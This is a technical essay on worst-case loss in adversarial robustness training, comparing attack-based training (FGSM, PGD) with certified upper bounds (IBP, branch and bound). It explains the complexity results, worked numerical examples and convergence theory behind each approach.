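# Worst-Case Loss in Robust Training: Why Attacks and Certified Bounds Stand In for the True Maximum

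## The worst-case loss and why it cannot be computed exactly

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by changing each pixel's value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Robust training aims to produce models that still give the right answer under such changes. It matters wherever someone has a reason to fool the model, and in systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers want a guarantee that covers untested inputs.

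Ideally, robust training would use the permitted alteration of each training example that causes the highest loss. No known method finds that alteration quickly enough for neural networks of useful size, so researchers train on substitutes. They use either the highest loss found by a search, which may be below the true maximum, or a proven upper bound on the loss from any permitted input, which may be far above it.

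### The training problem

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a list of pixel values), gives each class a score, and predicts the class with the highest score. The adversary may replace x with any x′ from a perturbation set, usually every input within distance ε of x. Most work on provable robustness measures distance by the largest change to any single coordinate, so the adversary may change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual values of ε are 2/255 and 8/255 of the full brightness range.

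This box around x is a simplification of the set people care about, which is all images that a person would think look much the same as x. That set is extremely hard to characterise, as *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, acknowledges, whereas the box can be written down.

A margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class. A ten-class problem has nine margins, and the classifier is right when all nine are positive. It is robust at x when all nine stay positive across the perturbation set. Training minimizes a loss that falls as the margins rise. With two classes and a single margin z, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), using the natural logarithm. This is close to zero when z is large and positive, and close to −z when z is large and negative. With more classes, the sum inside the logarithm has one exponential term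 for each wrong class. The worst-case loss at x is the highest loss on any input in the perturbation set.

Robust training then means choosing the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of the max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ; x′, y),

where y is the correct label, S(x) the perturbation set and L the loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, credit this min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018. The order of the two operations matters. Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the adversary moves second: it knows the weights and picks a separate perturbation for each input.

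This adversary may be stronger than any real attacker, who has limited computing power and may be no better than the defender at finding the worst input. The tutorial accepts this but warns that nobody has precisely defined an attacker's "power", and that a defence built on a guess about it fails as soon as someone writes a better search. That is a fair argument for keeping the true maximum as the target, even for people who doubt that any attacker will reach it.

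### Linear classifiers have an exact answer

For a linear classifier with two classes the inner maximum takes one line of arithmetic. The margin is z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. If the adversary adds δᵢ to coordinate i, the margin changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term depends on its own δᵢ and no other, so the adversary can minimise the terms one at a time. The lowest value of wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, which it gets by moving coordinate i a full ε against the sign of its weight. The lowest margin in the perturbation set is therefore

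z − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|),

and since the loss only rises as the margin falls, putting this number into the loss gives the worst-case loss exactly. With weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the margin drops by 0.35, whatever the input was.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula and used it to explain why small changes do so much damage. The drop grows with the number of coordinates, even though no single coordinate moves further than ε. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier of this kind, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on ordinary images and 99 per cent under the worst perturbation at ε = 0.25. Because the formula is exact, no other attack within the same budget could raise the 99 per cent error rate.

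With more than two classes, each margin has its own formula and its own worst perturbation. We can still determine whether the classifier is robust at x, because it is robust exactly when every margin's minimum is positive. But the loss combines the margins, and a single perturbation usually cannot minimize all of them at once. Computing the loss from the separate minima therefore gives an upper bound that may be slightly above the true worst case.

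A stack of linear layers is still a linear map plus a constant. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that for such networks each of the standard verification questions is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The activation functions between the layers, rather than depth alone, make the maximum hard to find.

### What a ReLU changes

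The most common activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). A unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise.

A network with one input and two such units is enough to show the difficulty. Let the original input be x = 0, let the adversary choose any value from −1 to 1, and let the margin be

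z = 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, ReLU(x) is active and ReLU(−x) is zero, so the margin is z = 2 − x. When x is negative, ReLU(−x) is active instead, and z = 2 + 3x. Both pieces are linear and fall as x moves away from zero, so the margin is lowest at the ends of the interval. It is 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1, where the network misclassifies. At the original input, x = 0, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.127. The worst-case loss is log(1 + e) = 1.313, about ten times as high.

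The same procedure works on any ReLU network. Once every unit is fixed as either on or off, the network is linear. Requiring the input to produce that pattern adds linear constraints, and a linear program finds the lowest margin under them. The lowest result across all patterns is the worst-case margin. The difficulty is the number of patterns, since n units can mean 2ⁿ separate problems, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision avoidance system called ACAS Xu, had 300 units each, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

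Many patterns never occur. In the small example, the two units cannot both be on, because x would have to be both positive and negative. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound that accounts for this. A network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. That is manageable for two or three inputs and a couple of layers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so even with a single hidden layer the bound is of order n^3072.

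A small perturbation set helps more, because when ε is small, many units stay on or stay off for every input the adversary can choose. Only the undecided units multiply the number of cases to check. Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many units, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more. But the number of undecided units depends on the network and on ε, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it low.

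### The hardness results

Enumerating patterns is a crude method, but evidence from complexity theory suggests that no fast general method exists to replace it. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether any permitted input produces a given kind of output, such as a negative margin. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" once it has the right hint. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and a fast general method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in the class.

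Their proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each clause in the puzzle joins three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. In the network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and small groups of ReLUs compute the clauses. Because an input can also be 0.4, which is neither true nor false, the construction needs a component that rejects such values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the original component accepted every input between 0 and 1. Their replacement uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

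Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that a "yes" is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had used the offending input as the hint, without showing that such an input can always be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, and a linear program then checks whether an offending input with that pattern exists. It follows that the difficulty comes entirely from the ReLUs, and the problem becomes easy when their number stays below a fixed limit. Sälzer and Lange had seen no reason to doubt the original result, and their repairs strengthened it by showing that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

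A construction in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) illustrates the obstacle using MaxCut, the problem of splitting points joined by lines into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. MaxCut is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. The construction gives each point an input between 0 and 1. For each line joining points i and j, it adds ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|. With all other inputs fixed, the total is convex in each input, so moving that input to either 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger total, never lowers the total. Some maximum therefore has every input at exactly 0 or 1. Those values split the points into two groups, and the total is the number of lines between them.

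In terms of robust training, the original input is ½ in every coordinate, ε is ½, and the margin is some threshold minus the total. The classifier is then robust exactly when no split cuts as many lines as the threshold, so a program that could always decide robustness quickly would also solve MaxCut quickly. An attack that raises the total step by step from some starting point can miss the maximum, because it can stop at a split that no single-point move would improve even though a larger cut exists.

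Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. That leaves little hope for a fast attack or a fast bound guaranteed to land within, say, a factor of ten of the true maximum on every network. They also show that simply enumerating the linear pieces is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves hardness even for extremely narrow networks.

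Soltanalian showed that adding a little random noise to every weight does not make the hard networks easy to verify, so their hardness does not depend on delicate coincidences among the weights that real training would never produce. At a fixed noise level of 2⁻¹¹, the 3-SAT networks keep their answers with overwhelming probability, and a verifier that was always right and fast on average over the noise would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP.

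These results have two limits. First, they concern the worst network someone could construct, and Soltanalian states explicitly that the theorem makes no claim about typical trained networks. As far as anyone knows, a trained image classifier does not have a logic puzzle hidden in it. Second, the results rest on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which says that some problems with quickly checkable answers cannot be solved quickly. Most researchers believe it, but nobody has proved it, as Maier (2026) noted in late November in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. AI systems had just settled its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof on the same day.

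### Verifiers, and what exact training would take

Experiments can test whether practical networks are hard to verify by running a verifier, a program that tries to prove a trained network robust around an input. Given enough time, a complete verifier always determines whether the network is robust there. An incomplete verifier quickly computes a lower bound on the margin from a relaxation, a simplified description of the network's outputs that can include some it cannot actually produce. If the bound is positive, the network is robust around that input, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may be loose. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the relaxation as taking polynomial time and the complete method as taking exponential time in the worst case.

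Complete verifiers mostly use branch and bound, which combines a fast bounding method with exhaustive search. The program first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set. If that bound is not positive, the program picks an undecided ReLU and splits the problem in two, with the unit on in one half and off in the other. The network is closer to linear on each half, so the bounds are tighter. The program discards any half whose bound is positive and keeps splitting the rest until nothing remains or it finds an input that the network misclassifies. This can take only a few splits, but in the worst case the program has to go through every on/off pattern of the undecided ReLUs.

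Verification has become faster. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, single properties took anything from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, allowed 116 seconds for each property. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on graphics processors. The organisers also used the hardness proof to build a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas encoded as networks with one hidden layer. The right answers are known in advance, so the benchmark can be used to catch verifiers that give wrong ones.

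For another benchmark in the same competition, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, using 10,000 test images for each and allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer. A wide seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 accounted for 1,433 of these, or 14.33 per cent of its images, while a network of the same design at ε = 8/255 timed out on 1.32 per cent. Most questions about these networks are therefore tractable, but an appreciable share are not, even though the networks were trained to make verification easier.

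Testing a finished network takes one such run per image, but training takes one per image on every pass through the data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a modest schedule of 100 passes requires 5 million runs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) limited the verifier to 600 seconds per image when testing finished networks. If every run took that long, 5 million runs would take 3 billion seconds, or about 95 years.

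The 600 seconds are an upper limit. Many runs stop sooner, and the work can be spread over many machines. At one second per image, the total would fall to 58 days on a single machine, which a well-funded laboratory could manage. But computing a training loss takes more work than verification, because a verifier can stop once it has determined whether the lowest margin is positive, while the loss requires the value of the minimum itself. The weights also change with every training step, so the worst input found for an image on one pass may not be the worst on the next. The tutorial chapter rejects exact training for much the same reasons, because it would require solving an integer program, with as many variables as the network has hidden units, for every example on every pass.

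### Bounds from below and from above

With the exact value out of reach, one can still trap it between two numbers. Suppose an attack, any search through the perturbation set, ends at some input. The loss there cannot exceed the maximum, because the input is one of those over which the maximum runs. A certified bound comes from the opposite direction. A relaxation gives limits that no permitted input can break, and putting the lowest conceivable margins into the loss gives a number at or above the maximum. Hence

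attack loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ certified bound.

Training on the attack loss is adversarial training. Training on the certified bound is the original form of certified training.

The small network from before shows both gaps. Suppose the attack is PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss while staying inside the perturbation set. If it starts at x = 0.1, where the loss increases to the right, it moves to x = 1 and stops with a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313. It never reaches the left side, where the misclassified input lies. Any start to the left of zero would have reached that input, which is one reason practitioners repeat attacks from random starting points.

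Interval bound propagation (IBP), the relaxation that needs the least computation, gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss by keeping only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Here ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. IBP does not track that both depend on the same x, so it allows both to equal 1 at once. This gives a margin of 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 and a loss of 2.127, which no input produces.

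If the constant in the margin rises from 2 to 3.5 and nothing else changes, the lowest margin becomes 0.5, so the network is robust. IBP still subtracts 4 and gets a lower bound of −0.5, which doesn't show whether the network is robust.

| | Margin, constant 2 | Loss, constant 2 | Margin, constant 3.5 | Loss, constant 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input, x = 0 | 2 | 0.127 | 3.5 | 0.030 |
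| Attack from 0.1, ending at x = 1 | 1 | 0.313 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| True worst case, x = −1 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| IBP bound | −2 | 2.127 | −0.5 | 0.974 |

With the constant at 2, the attack found no misclassified input although one existed, and with the constant at 3.5, the bound gave a false alarm when there was none. An attack can't give a false alarm, because any misclassified input it finds is real, and a bound can't miss a misclassified input, because a positive certified margin proves that none exists. *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same kind of false alarm in a two-input network, where the lowest margin is 0.3 but interval bounds give −0.6.

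In the small network, branch and bound can prove that the margin is positive with a single split at x = 0. When x ≥ 0, ReLU(−x) is zero and the margin is at least 2.5. When x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is zero and the margin is at least 0.5.

To see how each substitute affects training, suppose that training can adjust only the constant in this example. The network is robust once the constant exceeds 3. The attack from 0.1 stops finding failures once the constant exceeds 1, so a trainer who trusted it could stop much too early. IBP certifies the network only once the constant exceeds 4, so training would keep raising the constant after the network was already robust. In a real network, that extra training can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, because the same weights also classify those images.

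Published results usually give accuracies, and there the order turns round, which is a common source of confusion. An attack that finds too little damage makes the loss look too low and the accuracy look too high. So

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy,

where certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved the classification correct over the whole perturbation set, and empirical robust accuracy is the share still classified correctly under a given attack. In De Palma's main experiment on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the new training method produced networks that on average classified 81.59 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, 70.62 per cent survived, and the verifier could certify 64.43 per cent. The true robust accuracy is somewhere between the last two figures, and about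 six images in a hundred remain undecided.

That interval is narrow because the training aimed at provability. On the same images and at the same ε, a network that De Palma trained purely against attacks still classified 73.26 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier could certify only 1.2 per cent. The verifier failed to finish, so the true figure could be almost anywhere in between, and the low certified figure does not show that the network is fragile. The gap is smaller for the competition's wide CIFAR-10 network, where 60.28 per cent of cases were certified and 14.33 per cent timed out, so the true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61 per cent.

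The ordering holds only when all the figures refer to the same test images. In De Palma's comparison on TinyImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, one network's certified accuracy (32.6 per cent) is higher than its accuracy under attack (32.30 per cent) because the certified figure covers only the first 500 test images. The verifier was too slow to run on all of them.

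## The case for training on attacks

Adversarial training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so reducing that bound does not prove that a model is robust. Supporters accept this because an attack takes only a handful of gradient computations per image, while a complete verifier can take minutes.

### The single-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the cheapest attack in common use, the fast gradient sign method. It borrows the exact solution for a linear classifier, in which the adversary moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. A neural network has no single weight for each coordinate, but its loss has a gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each coordinate changes. The attack treats the loss as linear, with those rates as its slopes, and moves to

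x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ; x, y)),

where sign turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in ordinary training, supplies all 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image in one backward pass through the network.

If the loss were linear across the box, x′ would maximize it exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks were close enough to linear for this to work, and they took the attack's success as evidence. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent of the attacked MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

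*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found it false. The original and attacked images lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network was significantly more non-linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. So the gradient at x can give a starting direction without locating the maximum loss. Networks trained on the single-step attack can also learn to withstand it while remaining defenceless against stronger attacks.

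### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used an attack that takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. They traced the min-max problem itself back to Abraham Wald's work on statistics, which began in 1939. What they added was the claim that, for neural networks, gradient methods could solve it in practice. Each step of their attack, PGD, is

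x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α sign(∇ₓL(θ; x(t), y)) ],

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point that has left the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. For the usual box, projection is simple clipping. A coordinate that has risen above xᵢ + ε goes back to xᵢ + ε, and one that has dropped below xᵢ − ε goes back to xᵢ − ε.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, which requires a second clipping. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that, for the box, applying the two clippings in either order gives the exact projection. When the perturbation set is a ball measured by straight-line distance, applying the two projections in turn still yields a permitted image, but not always the nearest one.

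In the small network from the previous section, the attack from x = 0.1 with a step size of 0.25 moves to 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85. The next step would reach 1.1, but the projection cuts it back to 1, where every later step also ends. PGD moves uphill on the loss, so "descent" is a misnomer, as Cevher (2023) points out in the university lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. The name fits only if PGD is seen as descending the negative of the loss.

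Mądry and colleagues used attacks of 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and seven steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. Either schedule can move a coordinate from the centre of the box to its edge, but not from one edge to the opposite one. The starting point therefore matters, and they chose it at random within the box. An evaluator can restart the attack many times and keep the highest loss, but in training they considered one start per image sufficient because each image gets a new start on every pass through the data.

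### Updating the weights

The rest of the training loop is ordinary. For each small batch of images, the trainer runs the attack against the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, averages it over the batch, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. With seven attack steps, each update takes eight backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

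This update treats the attacked image as if it were a fixed training example. That looks like a mistake, because the worst input depends on the weights. When the weights change, the loss at x′ changes, and the location of the worst input may change as well. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, shows when the trainer can ignore the second effect. Write the worst-case loss as

φ(θ) = max over x′ in S of L(θ; x′, y).

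The theorem assumes that S is compact (the box is, because it is bounded and includes its edges), that L is differentiable in θ for every x′, and that this gradient varies continuously. If a single input x* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ; x*, y), with x* held fixed.

For the box, the movement of x* contributes nothing to the derivative. Some coordinates of x* sit at a limit because the loss would keep rising beyond it, and a tiny change in the weights leaves them there. The others sit between the limits at a point where the loss is flat, so shifting them slightly barely changes the loss.

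Neural networks do not quite meet these conditions. A ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will in practice never land exactly on a kink, and Liang and colleagues state a version of the theorem that allows for kinks. Both versions still require a true maximiser, which PGD is not guaranteed to find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that for this reason the theorem "does not strictly apply", and justifies adversarial training by its success in practice.

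The 2017 experiments gave some support to that defence. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training. The final loss on attacked images also fell as Mądry and colleagues made the networks larger. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify ordinary images.

Mądry and colleagues also examined the robust MNIST network and found that it had learned a defence during training. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Each of these filters computes ReLU(ax − b) for each pixel x, so a pixel far enough below the threshold gives zero under any perturbation the adversary is allowed. When they built these features in by hand and left out adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

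### When the attack stops at a local maximum

To see what a missed maximum does to the weight update, give the small network's two units adjustable weights, so that the margin is

z = 2 − w₁ ReLU(x) − w₂ ReLU(−x),

with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3 as before. The loss log(1 + e^(−z)) rises at the rate 1/(1 + e^z) as the margin falls. At x = 1 only w₁ affects the margin, and at x = −1 only w₂ does.

| | Loss | Loss gradient for w₁ | Loss gradient for w₂ |
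|---|---|---|---|
| Attack from 0.1, ending at x = 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0 |
| True worst case, x = −1 | 1.313 | 0 | 0.731 |

The gradient computed at the attack's point changes the wrong weight. With a learning rate of 1, one update lowers w₁ to 0.731 and leaves w₂ at 3, so the worst-case loss stays at 1.313. The same update computed at the true worst point would lower w₂ to 2.269 and the worst-case loss to 0.837, and a second such update would make the network robust. If every attack starts from 0.1, w₁ takes six updates to fall below zero, and w₂ is still at 3. Only after that does the slope of the loss at 0.1 reverse, so that the attack moves left.

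Liang and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which training stops. Their network has one weight θ and the loss max(θx′, 0)², with x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, where the gradient for θ is 2. But the loss is flat at the original input, x′ = 0, so an attack that starts there doesn't move. The gradient for θ at that point is zero, so the weight never changes.

Mądry and colleagues replied to this kind of objection. They considered a subset S′ of the perturbation set, small enough that the point PGD found has the highest loss in it. Danskin's theorem then applies to S′, and the update lowers the worst-case loss for an adversary confined to S′. If the point was an adversarial example, training has at least reduced the loss there.

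In the small network, S′ could be the interval from 0 to 1. The reply is correct about that interval, where the update lowers the highest loss from 0.313 to 0.248. But it doesn't cover the other half of the perturbation set, where the misclassified input lies. We can infer progress on the whole set from progress on S′ only if we also assume that the attacks will eventually find the other dangerous regions, or that those regions are no worse than the ones already found.

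Random starts are meant to supply the first of these. If the start is uniform between −1 and 1, half of all starts lead to x = −1. The probability that k independent restarts all miss it is 2^(−k), which is less than one in a thousand for ten restarts. Even with one start per pass, about half the passes would produce a gradient for w₂, and training would soon repair the network.

The factor of one half is specific to this example. In general, if an attack reaches the true maximum from a share p of the starting points in the perturbation set, k restarts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. In high dimensions, p can be too small for any practical number of restarts to help.

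Mądry and colleagues had experimental evidence for the second possibility, that the other maxima are no worse. They took a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each until the loss levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, for both normally and adversarially trained networks. The runs had reached many separate maxima of similar height, since the end points were far apart, in directions almost at right angles to one another, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them.

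They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, which protects against adversaries with limited computing power rather than all conceivable ones. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, but argued that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

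PGD restarts can reach similar losses and still all fall far short of the true maximum. Suppose a network has 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and applies the small network's two units to each input separately, then subtracts all the results from a constant. PGD moves each coordinate to the end of its range on the same side of zero as its start, which subtracts either 1 or 3. A random start therefore subtracts about 6,144 in total, with a standard deviation of about 55. Of 100,000 restarts, practically all would subtract between 5,900 and 6,400, with end points nearly at right angles to one another. The true maximum is 9,216, and a single start has a 2^(−3072) chance of reaching it, or about 1 in 10^925.

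Trained networks may look nothing like this example, but it shows that attack losses can cluster tightly and still fall far below the maximum. The example also gives some support to adversarial training. Each run pushes about half of the coordinates to the left and so produces gradients for about half of the dangerous weights. Training would therefore fix this network fairly quickly, even though the attack loss is always far below the maximum.

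### When several inputs are equally bad

Even with a perfect attack, a training update can raise the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) showed that this can happen, however small the learning rate, when several inputs tie for the highest loss and the update is computed at one of them.

In an example from Cevher's lecture, the loss is θδ and the adversary chooses δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so the update makes θ negative and |θ| increases.

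This contradicts a corollary that Mądry and colleagues had drawn from Danskin's theorem, and the slip in their proof is instructive. In its full form, the theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over all maximisers x* of h · ∇_θ L(θ; x*, y).

Where maximisers tie, the worst-case loss φ can have a kink and rise in both directions, as |θ| does at zero. Mądry and colleagues set the direction h equal to the gradient at one maximiser and correctly found that φ rises along h. They then concluded that φ must fall in the opposite direction, which follows where φ is smooth but not at a kink.

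Exact ties are probably rare in a real network, but near-ties could cause similar trouble because an update of ordinary size that lowers one maximum can leave another one higher. If the maxima cluster as tightly as the 2017 experiment suggested, near-ties are common.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi. The trainer attacks from several starting points and computes the weight gradient at each end point. DDi picks the shortest weighted average of those gradients, rescales it to length one and moves the weights in the opposite direction. Unless the shortest average is zero, a small enough step in this direction lowers the loss at every end point. In the |θ| example, the gradients 1 and −1 average to zero, and θ = 0 is the best value.

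When both weights of the small network equal 1, the worst-case loss of 0.313 occurs at both ends of the interval, with gradients (0.269, 0) and (0, 0.269). A step against either gradient lowers the loss at only one end, which leaves the worst-case loss unchanged. The shortest weighted average of the two gradients is (0.134, 0.134), and a step against it lowers the loss at both ends.

Experimental results for DDi are mixed. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale each unit's values using statistics from the current batch) gained robustness faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and trained more stably. Plain PGD training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and they had no theoretical explanation for this. Cevher, a co-author, remarks in the lecture that "the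 lack of descent does not seem to matter" in practice.

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tried DDi on text classifiers. On a set of film reviews, it seemed to raise accuracy under one word-substitution attack from 20.42 to 61.07 per cent. But rescaling every update to length one had made the classifier almost 100 per cent confident in all its answers, which left the attack very little signal to follow. When they corrected for the overconfidence, accuracy under the attack fell to 23.08 per cent.

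Some of the improvement survived in other runs. With seven attack steps during training instead of three, accuracy after the correction was 31.21 per cent. Using five end points instead of three, still with seven steps, lowered it to 29.92 per cent. In these runs, a longer search helped, but adding more maximisers, the central idea of DDi, did not.

### What convergence theory guarantees

A proof that adversarial training produces a robust network would settle much of this argument. Such proofs exist, but they rely on restrictive assumptions. According to Mianjy and Arora (2023) in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, earlier results for non-linear networks either assumed that the optimal attack was available or guaranteed a low training loss only against whatever attack the trainer used, without analysing the attack itself. One of these results also required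 a network whose width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Mianjy and Arora analyse PGD and the weight updates together for networks of any width with one hidden layer, where training adjusts only that layer. The networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a positive constant instead of setting them to zero. The analysis assumes that a flat boundary separates the two classes, that every example is at least a distance γ from it, and that ε, measured here as straight-line distance, is smaller than γ.

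Mianjy and Arora also change what the attack maximises, from the usual log(1 + e^(−z)) to −log(1 + e^z). In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) consider the usual choice the wrong target for an attack. With two classes, both expressions are highest where the margin is lowest, so the worst input is the same, but the shape of the new one lets Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD makes progress.

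Under these assumptions, training finds a network for which the probability of a successful attack is arbitrarily small, if we count only attacks that push the margin below some negative threshold and ignore those that only just succeed. The number of weight updates grows as 1/((γ − ε)²r²), where r is the tolerated error, so raising ε from half of γ to nine-tenths of it takes roughly 25 times as many updates. Each update needs a number of attack steps proportional to ε²/r. Halving r therefore multiplies the total work by eight, or by 32 in the worst case, which allows for growing weights.

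The threshold is a serious restriction even though, as Mianjy and Arora note, one can make it arbitrarily small by shrinking the weights of the output layer. Doing so shrinks every margin by the same factor, so the threshold stays just as large relative to the network's outputs. The bound on the number of updates also grows without limit as the leaky ReLU approaches an ordinary one. Mianjy and Arora also say that data of this kind do not need a neural network. A linear classifier would do, and its worst case has an exact formula.

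Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, drop the assumption about the data. They prove that adversarial training of a shallow network can come arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error under attack for general data distributions, if the trainer stops early enough that the weights remain near their starting values. But their proof assumes an ideal adversary that always finds the worst input, and PGD may not find it.

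Even a perfect adversary does not guarantee that training will produce a robust classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game in which the classifier and the adversary take turns giving their best response to each other's last move. Even with a linear classifier, this process may never converge, although the game has a unique equilibrium, at which the classifier is robust. Practical training changes the weights only slightly between attacks, so it may not behave the same way.

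Recent theory still concentrates on simple models. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies logistic regression, where the adversarial training problem is convex, so the weights cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies a non-linear network, but one trained on only two points, −1 and 1, and without attacks. It proves that the robustness margin converges slowly even in this simple setting. For deep ReLU networks on real images, the case for training on attacks still rests on experiments.

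## The case for training on certified upper bounds

An attack loss equals the worst-case loss minus whatever the attack missed. Training can therefore lower it either by making the network more robust or by making the attack miss more, and the attack loss alone can't distinguish the two. A certified bound equals the worst-case loss plus some slack, so it falls only if the worst-case loss or the slack falls. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses this difference to argue for training on upper bounds. A loose lower bound makes the objective too low, which can lead an optimiser towards weights on which the attack happens to fail, whereas a loose upper bound makes the objective too high, so the optimiser tends to move away from weights where the bound is loose.

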